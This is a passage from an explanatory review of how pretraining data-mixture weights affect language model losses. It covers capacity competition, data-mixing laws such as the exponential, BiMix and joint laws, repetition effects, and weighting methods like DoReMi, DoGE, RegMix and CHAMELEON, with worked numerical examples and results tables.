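L_i ≈ c_i x_i^−b_i + A_i (D h_i)^−a_i + E_i

The first term comes from missing skills, and the second is the noise term. D h_i is the number of training tokens from domain i, and A_i and a_i describe how hard the domain is to learn. E_i is the loss no model can avoid.

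The noise term depends on the training weights differently from the first term, so the two terms no longer have their minimum at the same mixture. In the earlier example of two domains with room for 30 skills, suppose that the developer cares about both domains equally, and that the noise is 0.01/h_1 in the first domain and 0.04/h_2 in the second, which is harder to learn.

| Training weights | Average loss from missing skills | Average loss from noise | Total |
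|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.117 |
| 36% and 64% | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.113 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

Moving from equal weights to 36% and 64% makes the allocation of capacity slightly worse, but the reduction in noise more than makes up for it. Giving the harder domain extra weight therefore helps, even though the developer does not care more about that domain. Moving to 20% and 80% is too much. Dai and Zheng also cite Medvedev and colleagues (2025), who found in a mathematical analysis that training on different proportions from those in the test almost always improves test performance.

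The formula also implies that the best mixture changes with scale. Training a model of the same size for longer reduces the noise, which moves the best training weights towards the target weights. Capacity is less scarce in a larger model. A developer who tunes the weights on a small model may therefore choose the wrong ones for a large model.

### How well the account fits trained models

Dai and Zheng tested their formula on 64 models that other researchers had already trained. Each had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 25 billion tokens from 17 domains of the Pile, in random proportions that differed between models. They fitted the formula to some of the models and used it to predict the domain losses of the rest.

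| Formula | Mean relative error | Fitted constants for 17 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, capacity and noise | 1.53% | 85 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 2.06% | 51 |
| Best earlier law | 2.21% | 595 |

Shukor and colleagues proposed the best earlier law, choosing its form to fit the data rather than deriving it from an account of learning. The 64 models supply at most 1,088 domain losses, and a formula with 595 constants can easily fit chance variation in so few data points, so some of the advantage over the earlier law may come from the number of constants rather than the theory. Comparing the two versions of Dai and Zheng's own formula is more informative. The capacity term alone predicts the losses to within about 2%, and adding a noise term removes a quarter of the remaining error.

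They then trained new models on mixtures chosen with the formula. In four tests, with different models and sets of domains, these mixtures gave a lower target loss than those chosen with the earlier laws. They also checked whether the formula could predict how the best mixture changes with scale. After fitting it to models with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, they calculated the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The larger model did better on that mixture than on the one that was best for the small models. In a second test, they extrapolated from 122 million parameters to 1 billion, and the predicted mixture matched one that Shukor and colleagues had fitted using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

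A good fit does not prove the account is correct, and some of its assumptions are too simple. For example, real domains do not divide cleanly into common skills they all share and rare skills that belong to only one. Dai and Zheng tested this assumption with synthetic data in which up to 40% of the rare skills occurred in more than one domain, and the formula still fitted well. They expect this because the total frequency of a skill that several domains need stays fairly stable when the weights shift, so the model is less likely to gain or lose it.

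Dai and Zheng derive the noise term under assumptions that are further from practice. They use linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and assume that the model sees each training example once. Language models are much more complicated, and developers often repeat their best data. The formula also covers only the domains in the training mixture, so it doesn't predict performance on a new domain or a reasoning test.

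In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) looked for capacity competition more directly. They trained small, medium and large models on one fixed mixture of mathematical and general-knowledge text. For each kind of text, they divided the improvement from small to large by the improvement from small to medium. After 2,000 training steps, the ratio was 2.4 for mathematics and 4.3 for knowledge. If a larger model had proportionally more capacity for both, the ratios should have been similar. Li, Gu and Zhang conclude that training divides capacity differently as models grow. But that conclusion depends on the two losses falling at similar rates as capacity rises, and a difference in those rates could account for some of the gap.

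### Thresholds

In Dai and Zheng's formula, losses change gradually with the weights, because every domain has some very common skills that are worth learning even at a low weight. The result is different for a domain of many equally rare facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports experiments with 320,000 invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The researchers mixed the biographies with web pages from FineWeb-Edu and rephrased and reordered the sentences each time a biography appeared. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

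Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Doubling the biographies' share of the training data from 10% to 20% had no effect on recall, while increasing it from 25% to 45% raised recall from almost nothing to more than half of the facts. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when the share was 30% or less and about 80% of the facts when it was 40%.

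The smaller model with a 20% share of biographies did not catch up when it trained for longer. The researchers extended its run from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of the facts. At a 40% share, the model had seen each biography only about 400 times and recalled 40% of the facts. The number of times a model sees a fact therefore can't explain the difference. The fact's share of the mixture matters here, as expected if the biographies are competing with web text for capacity.

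The paper explains the threshold as the solution to a packing problem, in which each unit of capacity should go wherever it reduces the average loss most. When all the facts in a domain are equally common, each unit used on them reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. With web text, the most useful patterns come first, so each further unit reduces the loss by less. The best plan is to use capacity on web text until another unit there would reduce the loss no more than a unit used on the facts, and then to store the facts.

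The range can be narrow, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose a model has room for 30 units, and its loss on web text is 1/x when it spends x units there. Storing all the biographies would take 10 units, and each of those units would reduce the loss on biographies by 0.005. Below a biography share of 18%, every unit reduces the weighted loss more when spent on web text, so the model stores no biographies. At 25%, it stores about half of them. Above 33%, it stores them all. A developer who tested only shares below 18% would conclude that the weight made no difference.

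Larger models have lower thresholds. They still have spare capacity when learning more from web text brings only small returns, so rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as a power of model size. The researchers measured an exponent of 1.15, against a predicted 1.28, so doubling a model's size more than halves the frequency a fact needs. They found a similar pattern in released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact is, they showed that larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects.

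The theory also predicts that discarding facts can increase the number a model learns, because the remaining facts then occur more often. The researchers confirmed this with models of 410 million parameters. When biographies made up 30% of the training mixture, using the full set of 1.28 million raised the model's loss on web text by 0.05 nats per token but left recall near zero. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the biographies, the model recalled 24% of the facts in the full set, which was nearly all the facts that remained. Recall rose to 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but fell almost to zero when they kept 63%.

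These biographies are much more uniform than an ordinary domain. Wikipedia, for example, contains famous and obscure facts, simple dates and difficult theories, and each may have its own threshold. Many sudden changes could look like one gradual improvement when averaged over the whole encyclopedia. The experiments also used small models and much larger shares than developers give to any single specialised source. The result is therefore most useful for individual facts and procedures. The researchers found similar thresholds when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

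### Transfer between domains

In these examples, extra weight for one domain has only hurt the others, but it can also help them if the domains share skills that the model has not yet learned. A shared skill's frequency in the mixture is the average of its frequencies in each domain, weighted by the domain weights.

Suppose that tracking nested brackets matters for 2% of tokens in code and 0.5% in mathematics, and that a model has room only for skills that matter for at least 0.5% of tokens in the mixture. If code and mathematics each have a weight of 10%, bracket tracking matters for 0.25% of the mixture and the model does not learn it. If the developer raises code to 30% and lowers forum posts to match, that share rises to 0.65%. The model then learns to track brackets and improves at mathematics, although the weight of mathematics has not changed. Dai and Zheng's formula leaves out this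 kind of transfer because it assumes that the model has already learned every shared skill.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from experiments on text outside the mixture. Thudi and colleagues wanted to predict a collection of mathematical web pages and the questions and answers from three tests of science and common sense, without training on any of them. They trained a separate low-compute model on each of their general training sources, found the blend of those models that best predicted the target text, and used the proportions of that blend as mixture weights. With models of 410 million parameters, these weights reduced the loss on the targets by 1% to 5%. Finding the weights took 0.15% as much computation as the final training run.

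Belenki and colleagues found that a mixture can make a model better at outside tasks but worse at predicting text from its training domains. They chose weights to minimize loss on four sets of test questions, and compared the resulting model with one trained with equal weights. Its average loss on the questions was 0.14 nats per token lower, but its average loss on the seven training domains was 0.26 higher. On ten other tests, which they had not used to choose the weights, the model scored an average of 38.2%, against 37.0% for a model trained with weights proportional to domain size. Training on some domains evidently improved the skills the tests needed more than training on others did.

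Measuring how much one training domain helps another is harder. A developer who adds code has to remove something else, so the change in loss combines the help from the code with the harm from the missing text. In the models that Belenki and colleagues trained, lower loss on C4 web pages correlated with higher test scores (0.77), while lower loss on GitHub code correlated weakly with lower scores (−0.34). The models that were best at code had probably seen more code and therefore less of everything else, so the negative correlation does not show that code is harmful.

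A fairer test would keep the amount of mathematics fixed, replace some forum posts with code, and measure the loss on mathematics. Even then, some of the change could come from removing the forum posts. When Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled the loss weight of mathematics in the earlier experiment, the general-knowledge score rose by less than one point. Competition alone should have lowered the score, so the rise is slight evidence of transfer.

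Transfer may also depend on the order of training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews findings that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. On this view, training on a specialised domain may help little until the model has learned enough from general text. That could be one reason a small amount of mathematics has such a large effect in midtraining.

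## How well can the effect of a mixture be predicted?

With seven domains and weights in steps of ten percentage points, there are 8,008 mixtures, and a developer can train a large model on very few of them. Researchers therefore train many small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures and measure their losses on held-out text. They fit a formula, known as a data-mixing law, to the results and use it to predict the losses for untried mixtures. Some laws also include model size and the number of training tokens, so that researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones.

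### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two domains from the Pile, GitHub code and web pages. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, in which the share of code ran from 25% to 75%. Once they had subtracted a constant from a domain's loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose. For k domains, their formula is

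L_i = c_i + b_i exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + … + t_ik h_k)

Here c_i is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove, and b_i sets the scale of the rest. The constant t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and it is negative when that training lowers the loss.

Suppose the loss on code depends only on code's own share, with c = 0.9, b = 1 and t = −4. The loss is then 1.57 nats at a share of 10%, 1.35 at 20% and 1.20 at 30%. Each extra ten percentage points removes a third of the remaining loss above 0.9.

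The t's for a domain can only be interpreted relative to each other, so their signs mean little on their own. Because the weights add up to one, adding the same number to all of these t's only multiplies the exponential by a constant, which a change in b_i cancels out. We can therefore tell from the losses whether code helps with mathematics more than forum posts do, but not whether code helps in absolute terms. Experiments on transfer have the same problem.

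Ye and colleagues chose this formula from four candidates, using 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted each candidate to 24 of the mixtures and tested it on the other eight. The exponential law's average error was 0.037 nats on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages, whereas guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. Two of the other candidates did far worse on code. The third, which has a separate exponential for each training domain, did about as well, so Ye and colleagues chose between the two by preferring the one with fewer constants, not by how well they fit the losses.

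In a larger test on five groups of text from the Pile, most of the t's between different groups were close to zero, so a group's loss depended mainly on its own share. But dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, for example, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

They then used the law to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They trained small proxy models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they used ordinary scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of training steps or model size, to extrapolate the losses to longer training and then to a larger model. They fitted the exponential law to the 20 extrapolated losses and found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The large model trained on that mixture needed 73% of the training steps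 to match the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture of RedPajama, a public dataset.

The method also worked for further training of an existing model. After trying four mixtures of the Pile and Python code, Ye and colleagues predicted the share of Python at which a 70-million-parameter model would learn Python without getting worse on the Pile. A training run confirmed the prediction.

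### Adding training length and model size

The exponential law needs k + 2 constants for each domain, or 528 for the 22 domains of the Pile. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, propose a formula with only five per domain:

L_i = (A_i / h_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

The number of training steps is s. The first factor falls as the domain's share rises, and the second falls towards C_i as training goes on. If α_i were 0.1, doubling the share would cut the loss by 7% at any point in training. The loss plotted against the share is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

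Ge and colleagues worked mainly with 280-million-parameter models. They report an average error below 0.2% when extrapolating losses. Their formula explained more than 97% of the variation on mixtures that were not used to fit it.

BiMix has few constants because it makes a domain's loss depend on that domain's share alone. The domains interact only because their shares add up to one, so BiMix cannot represent transfer between them. The predicted loss also goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, which is why Ye and colleagues rejected power laws. A model trained on no text from a domain can still predict that text moderately well from what it learned in other domains.

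Shukor and colleagues avoid the infinity and add the size of the model. Their additive law gives the loss on a target domain, which does not have to be part of the mixture:

L = E + 1 / (C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a lower bound on the loss. The second term is a penalty for the mixture, where C_i reflects how useful domain i is for the target and γ_i reflects how that usefulness grows with the domain's weight. If one domain has zero weight, the others keep the penalty finite. The last two terms are penalties for having only N parameters and D training tokens.

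Under the additive law, a larger model or a longer run lowers the loss by the same amount on every mixture. It can't change which mixture is best. The joint law removes this restriction by making A and B depend on the weights:

A_h = (C^A_1 h_1 + … + C^A_k h_k)^γ^A, and similarly for B_h

A larger model can then gain more from one mixture than from another, as in this invented example, which leaves out E and the penalty for limited text:

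| | Mixture penalty | Size penalty, small model | Total, small model | Size penalty, large model | Total, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mixture 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The small model does better on mixture 2 and the large one on mixture 1. Under the additive law, both mixtures would have the same size penalty, and mixture 1 would be better at every size. Capacity competition, as Dai and Zheng describe it, is one reason to expect such reversals.

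### Extrapolation to 7 billion parameters

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using up to 60 mixtures of seven domains at each size. They then predicted the losses of larger models trained on new mixtures, four at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion.

| Target domain | Error of additive law | Error of joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
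| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The joint law includes the additive law as a special case, so a properly fitted joint law always matches the small models at least as closely. On the large models, the joint law was more accurate for only two of the seven domains, although it halved the worst error. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law.

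An error of a few per cent is small only if changing the mixture moves the loss by much more. At the loss levels that Belenki and colleagues measured, the additive law's errors would be about 0.009 nats on C4 and 0.10 on Wikipedia, whereas changing from equal weights to weights by size moved those losses by 0.11 and 0.18 nats. The law is therefore precise enough to compare such mixtures on C4, but not on Wikipedia, unless its error there is nearly the same for every mixture and so doesn't affect their ranking. The test included too few large models to show whether it is.

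The small runs together took about four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter run. Much of that computation may be unnecessary, since the predictions hardly improved beyond about 10 different mixtures for three or four domains, or about 20 for six or eight. The best weights also changed little with the training method. With four domains, they were 34%, 17%, 32% and 17% when the size of the model's updates stayed constant, and 35%, 18%, 30% and 17% when it shrank during training, as is usual.

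Shukor and colleagues did the same for models that train on both images and text. They mixed plain text, captioned images, and documents with images among the paragraphs. According to the joint law, the best weight for the mixed documents falls as training gets longer, and larger models need more plain text. But models trained on the additive law's mixture, which is the same at every scale, were similar in quality to those trained on the joint law's mixtures, up to 8 billion parameters. The best mixture can evidently change with scale by too little to matter much over the range that developers test.

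### Objections to simple laws

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models, each with only 1 million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 domains of the Pile. They plotted the loss on each domain against its weight in the mixture, on logarithmic axes. The plot was nearly a straight line for one collection of mathematics problems, but not for most domains, including web pages. They conclude that scaling laws may miss much of how domains interact.

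This is a serious objection to BiMix, which predicts a domain's loss from only its share and the number of training steps. It is much weaker against the exponential, additive and joint laws, which use every domain's weight and so allow a domain's loss to vary at a fixed share when the rest of the mixture changes. The choice of mixtures may also explain why Ge and colleagues saw straight lines where Liu and colleagues did not. The lines in BiMix come from six runs on plausible recipes, such as a collection's default proportions, whereas the random mixtures in RegMix included extreme weights.

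Liu and colleagues train LightGBM, a standard program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on the 512 mixtures and their losses instead of fitting a formula. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues calls this implicit prediction, because it assumes that a relationship between weights and performance exists without specifying its form. For 64 new mixtures used to train 1-billion-parameter models, the predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for linear regression. Training all the tiny models took about 2% of the computation of one 1-billion-parameter run.

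They take this as evidence that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow. Ye and colleagues, and Li, Gu and Zhang, cite other studies in which the ranking changes. Both findings can be true, because random mixtures include many that are poor at any model size. The overall ranking can therefore be very stable even if the best few mixtures change places, and those are the ones a developer is choosing among.

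Methods that adjust the weights while a model trains, to save on proxy runs, can also go wrong by misestimating how the weights affect the loss. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined three such methods, Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, and showed that all three implicitly use a mixing law in which the loss on each domain after the next stretch of training depends linearly on the weights. Fitted to actual runs of 160-million-parameter models, this law explained 95% of the variation in the losses, and the exponential law explained 99%. Both forms fit well, but the three methods estimate the constants by shortcuts instead of fitting them, and the estimates were often wrong. DoReMi, for instance, in effect assumes that text from one domain improves predictions only for that domain.

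They compared the methods against equal weighting on six sets of two to seven domains each. The table reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Equal weighting gave perplexities from 17 to 47.

| Method | Sets on which it beat equal weights | Worst result against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | 0.55 higher |
| Exponential law | 4 of 6 | 1.64 higher |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | 6.90 higher |
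| DoGE | 1 of 6 | 1.84 higher |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | 0.20 lower |

Aioli estimates the constants by briefly varying the mixture during the run itself. It consistently reached lower perplexity than equal weights, but only by 0.5% to 1.2%.

The criticism about wrong constants does not apply to the exponential law, whose constants come from full training runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues left the law out of that check. It failed on one set of three domains and on the full set of seven, and they suspect that the ten runs they allowed for the fit were too few. That agrees with the finding by Shukor and colleagues that six or eight domains need about 20 mixtures. The law did much worse when the runs for the fit were short, totalling at most half the length of a full run. Its weights for the seven domains then gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal weights.

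### Repetition

Short runs can mislead because they repeat less text. If a proxy run has a sixteenth of the tokens and the same weights, it makes a sixteenth as many passes over each collection. A small, high-quality collection that the final run would repeat many times may be almost entirely new text in the proxy run, so a high weight on that collection looks better than it would be in the final run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues argue in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) that this is a main reason mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at full length.

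In one study, researchers mixed ordinary web pages with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing 117 million tokens, and judged the models only by their loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture had 15% WikiText, or about five epochs of it. In a run of 232 million tokens, the best mixture was WikiText alone, or two epochs. Using WikiText alone for the 3.74-billion-token run would have meant 32 epochs.

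Their remedy is to shrink the collection in proportion to the run. If the developer keeps a sixteenth of the articles and trains on a sixteenth of the tokens, the earlier formula gives (h × D/16) / (U/16) epochs, the same as in the full run. The next table shows how many percentage points of web text separated the best mixture in the shortest run from the best mixture in the full run.

| Model size | Full collection | Reduced collection |
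|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 |

The remedy worked for every model except the smallest. The 30-million-parameter model does best with about 24 epochs of WikiText, and a sixteenth of the collection has too little distinct text for it to learn from. The results were similar when Zhou and colleagues replaced WikiText with abstracts of medical papers.

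Developers can also find the best mixture at several run lengths and extend the trend. At 1.17 billion parameters with the full collection, this gave an error of 5 points using three lengths and 1 point using four, better than the same procedure with the reduced collection. But testing a single mixture at four lengths takes 94% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for the shortest length alone, so the main advantage of the reduced collection is that it needs less compute.

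An error in the mixture weights can have little effect on the loss, because the loss is almost flat near the best mixture. Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish 15% WikiText from 20%. With three sources, though, the mixture weights predicted from the shortest run raised a 757-million-parameter model's loss by 0.08 nats, even with reduced collections. Adding a second run length was enough to find the best mixture.

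The study used a simple trend line for comparison, so it did not test the published laws directly. It does show a gap in those laws, none of which includes repetition as a variable. Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of new text, and Ye and colleagues left out mixtures that would use up all the text in a domain. Olmo 3's training repeated its code and mathematical web pages, so the gap affects some of the weights that developers most want to set correctly.

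### A law based on capacity

The exponential, BiMix, additive and joint laws describe observed losses without deriving them from how a model learns. Li, Gu and Zhang derived theirs, published in March 2026, from capacity competition. In the earlier example of two domains, where capacity follows the square roots of the weights, a model with room for N skills has a loss on the first domain of

(√h_1 + √h_2) / (N √h_1)

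The numerator changes slowly, from 1.41 for equal weights to 1.34 for 80% and 20%. Treating it as a constant leaves a loss that falls with both the weight and the size of the model. The general law has one such term for each of several components of the text:

L = C + K_1 / (η_1^α_1 N^β_1) + K_2 / (η_2^α_2 N^β_2) + …

These components are hidden domains, such as factual recall or reasoning, that are inferred from the losses during fitting and differ from the developer's domains. η_i is the total weight that a mixture gives to component i. If the β's differ, a larger model reduces some terms faster than others, so the best mixture changes with model size. The derivation assumes that the η's vary only mildly between mixtures and that the loss falls with capacity at nearly the same rate for every component, so the law is less reliable for extreme mixtures.

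Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active for each token. They then trained a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active, on the mixture the law gave for that size. Its benchmark scores were up to 3% better than those from earlier methods, and the search for a mixture took half as much compute. They designed the procedure for midtraining, where developers have the most freedom to choose the mixture weights.

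Several of these papers, like Dai and Zheng's, report that their own method beats earlier ones, usually on models and domains its developers chose. The regularity that all the laws rely on is therefore more certain than any claim about which law is best.

That regularity is evidence that the training loss has separate parts. The domains' losses follow different curves, and a change in the weights that lowers one loss often raises another. If all the text were of one kind, the weights would make no difference and one curve would describe every domain. But the laws do not determine how many parts there are. When Ye and colleagues replaced their five labelled domains with hidden ones, the predictions improved, and they stayed accurate with many more than five hidden domains.

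Using a fitted law to select a mixture also requires specifying what the model is for, because the same fitted curves give different best mixtures for different targets. Shukor and colleagues have to list the target domains and may weight some more heavily than others, and Li, Gu and Zhang ask the user for a weight for each benchmark.

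## What are the weights chosen to achieve?

Developers have to supply a target for the weights because they cannot choose them by minimizing the training loss alone. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 nats per token on one domain and 2.5 on another. With equal weights, its average loss is 1.75. If the developer gives the first domain 90% of the weight and the second 10%, the average falls to 1.15 without any change to the model. For a fixed model, the average is always lowest when the most predictable domain has all the weight. Further training on the new mixture would reinforce the effect, since most of the training data would come from the easy domain.

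Belenki and colleagues trained a model with equal weights on seven domains, and its loss was lowest on GitHub code. A developer who chose the weights to minimize training loss would therefore train on code alone. If the developer could also choose any text, repeating one sentence for the whole run would give the lowest loss, but the model would be useless. Researchers therefore compare models on the same held-out text rather than by training loss.

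### Two levels of optimisation

Choosing weights systematically means solving one problem inside another, which Belenki and colleagues and *TANDEM* (2026) describe as bi-level optimisation. The inner problem is ordinary pretraining. For given mixture weights h, training looks for the parameters

θ(h) = the θ that minimises h_1 L_1(θ) + … + h_k L_k(θ)

The outer problem judges the trained model by a list of measures, T_1 to T_m, using target weights w. The developer looks for the h that minimises

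w_1 T_1(θ(h)) + … + w_m T_m(θ(h))

The mixture weights can affect this second sum only by changing the model, so moving weight to easy text no longer lowers the score by itself. The measures may be losses on held-out text or error rates on tests. The definition of cross-entropy does not determine which measures to include or how much each should count.

Equal mixture weights still involve a choice of target. *TANDEM* proves that they solve the outer problem when the target is the plain average of the domain losses, provided that each domain's loss is the same on training and held-out text. That average depends on how someone divided the text into domains. If a developer splits one of seven domains in two and keeps all the weights equal, the share of that text rises from a seventh to a quarter.

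With real models, limited text usually makes the best training weights differ from the target weights. Shukor and colleagues used their fitted laws to search for target mixtures of four domains that were also their own best training mixtures, and found only single-domain targets. The difference can have little effect, though. When Belenki and colleagues optimised the weights for the average loss on their seven domains, the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters was only 0.006 nats per token lower than with equal weights.

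### Four outer criteria

Solving the outer problem exactly would mean training a full model for every candidate mixture. DoReMi, published in 2023, instead adjusts the weights while a small model trains. Its criterion is the worst result on any domain. The developer first trains a small reference model with equal weights, and then trains a second small model to solve

min over θ, max over h of h_1 (L_1(θ) − R_1) + … + h_k (L_k(θ) − R_k)

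as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* sets it out. R_i is the reference model's loss on domain i, and the difference in brackets is the excess loss. The sum is greatest when the domain with the largest excess has all the weight, so the model has to reduce its worst excess.

In practice the weights move gradually. DoReMi multiplies each weight by e^(η × excess loss), where η sets the speed of change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two domains have equal weights, the small model's losses are 1.0 and 2.5, and the reference model's are 0.7 and 2.4. The excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, so with η = 1 the new weights are 55% and 45%. The first domain gains weight because the small model has more left to learn there. Without the reference model, the second would gain weight because its text is harder to predict. The large model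 then trains on the domain weights averaged over the small model's run.

The resulting weights depend on the reference model. If it learned a domain badly, the excess loss there looks small and the domain gets too little weight.

DoGE (2024) minimises the average held-out loss. It compares gradients, which list how much a loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. A domain gains weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of the held-out loss, because training on that domain will also reduce the held-out loss. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the first domain and (1, −1) for the second. If the held-out text is an equal mixture of the same domains, its gradient is the average, (1.5, 0). Multiplying each domain's gradient by this average entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 for the first domain and 1.5 for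 the second. A small update on the first domain would therefore reduce the held-out loss twice as fast, so DoGE gives it more weight.

RegMix, by Liu and colleagues, uses hundreds of tiny models to choose weights that minimise the loss on one domain. Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025) explain in *CHAMELEON* that this domain is Common Crawl web pages, because RegMix's developers found that the loss there best predicted test scores. Test results therefore influence the weights through the choice of domain.

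Belenki and colleagues use tests more directly. They take questions on school science, common sense and reading comprehension, join each question to its correct answer, and measure the loss on the combined text. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the developer chose the text to represent tasks the model should do well. They evaluate the finished models on ten other tests.

Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi, DoGE and RegMix with their own method, which uses no target text. It averages a small model's internal representations of each domain's documents and gives more weight to domains that resemble the others. Their largest models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same seven domains. The losses below are calculated from the perplexities they report for each domain.

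| Method | Average perplexity | Average loss (nats) | Average accuracy on 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 16.86 | 2.46 | 40.5% |
| DoReMi | 17.17 | 2.48 | 40.5% |
| DoGE | 16.26 | 2.47 | 40.4% |
| RegMix | 18.36 | 2.72 | 41.1% |
| CHAMELEON | 15.03 | 2.39 | 41.5% |

RegMix came last on average loss but second on the tests. Its weights are chosen to minimize loss on Common Crawl, where it had the lowest perplexity of the five, 24.7. Its perplexity on Wikipedia, which is not part of that criterion, was 20.1, more than twice the 8.7 of equal weights.

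Even the choice of average changes which weights rank higher. DoGE has a better average perplexity than equal weights but a worse average loss. Perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so differences on hard text count for more in an average of perplexities. DoGE was better than equal weights on web pages, which are hard to predict, and worse on Wikipedia and arXiv papers. Both averages treat the seven domains equally, and either would be a reasonable measure of average performance.

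The test scores differ by about one percentage point at most, so they do not establish which method is best. But CHAMELEON did well on both average loss and the tests, which suggests that a developer can sometimes improve the two together.

### Four models with 7 billion parameters

Shukor and colleagues compared targets at a larger scale. They used their additive law to find two sets of weights for seven domains. One minimised the average loss across those domains, and the other minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of instructions and answers that was not part of the training data. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens with each set, and two more such models, one with equal weights and one with the dataset's own proportions.

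| Weights | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 70 | 40 |
| Chosen for average loss | 56 | 32 | 60 | 71 | 40 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 | 46 | 70 | 40 |
| Dataset's own proportions | 52 | 25 | 51 | 70 | 43 |

CORE is the median score on a group of tests from DataComp-LM. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model trained on the dataset's own proportions did no better than that. The weights chosen for OpenHermes gave the best score on both tests and the lowest loss on OpenHermes, while the weights chosen for average loss gave the lowest average loss over the training domains.

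The ranking reverses on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where the dataset's own proportions scored 43 and the other three mixtures 40. The dataset's own proportions also beat equal weights on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so a gap of a few points on a single test may be chance. The 12-point range on MMLU is more convincing, although it may partly reflect practice with questions and answers rather than knowledge. The mixture with the best MMLU score contained 1% Wikipedia text, compared with 17% in the mixture chosen for average loss. The law gave a Wikipedia share of zero, which Shukor and colleagues raised to 1% by hand.

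### How one loss translates into another

Developers who choose weights by a held-out loss rely on that loss to predict other things they want. Shukor and colleagues say that target losses are known to correlate with performance on later tasks. The papers they cite for this include *LLMs on the Line* by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), subtitled "Data determines loss-to-loss scaling laws". A loss-to-loss law predicts a model's loss on one collection of text from its loss on another. If the training data determines the law, models of different sizes trained on the same mixture should follow a single curve, and changing the mixture should change the curve.

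Two of the 1-billion-parameter models that Belenki and colleagues trained illustrate how this could happen. One used the dataset's own proportions and the other used weights that Ye and colleagues had published.

| Weights | Average loss on training domains | Average loss on end-task text | Accuracy on ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own proportions | 2.13 | 3.04 | 37.0% |
| Published by Ye and colleagues | 2.14 | 3.12 | 35.3% |

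The first mixture is 79% web pages and the second is 38%. The two models predict the training domains almost equally well, but their losses on end-task text differ by 0.09 nats. Two models with the same average loss over the domains can therefore have different strengths that the average does not show.

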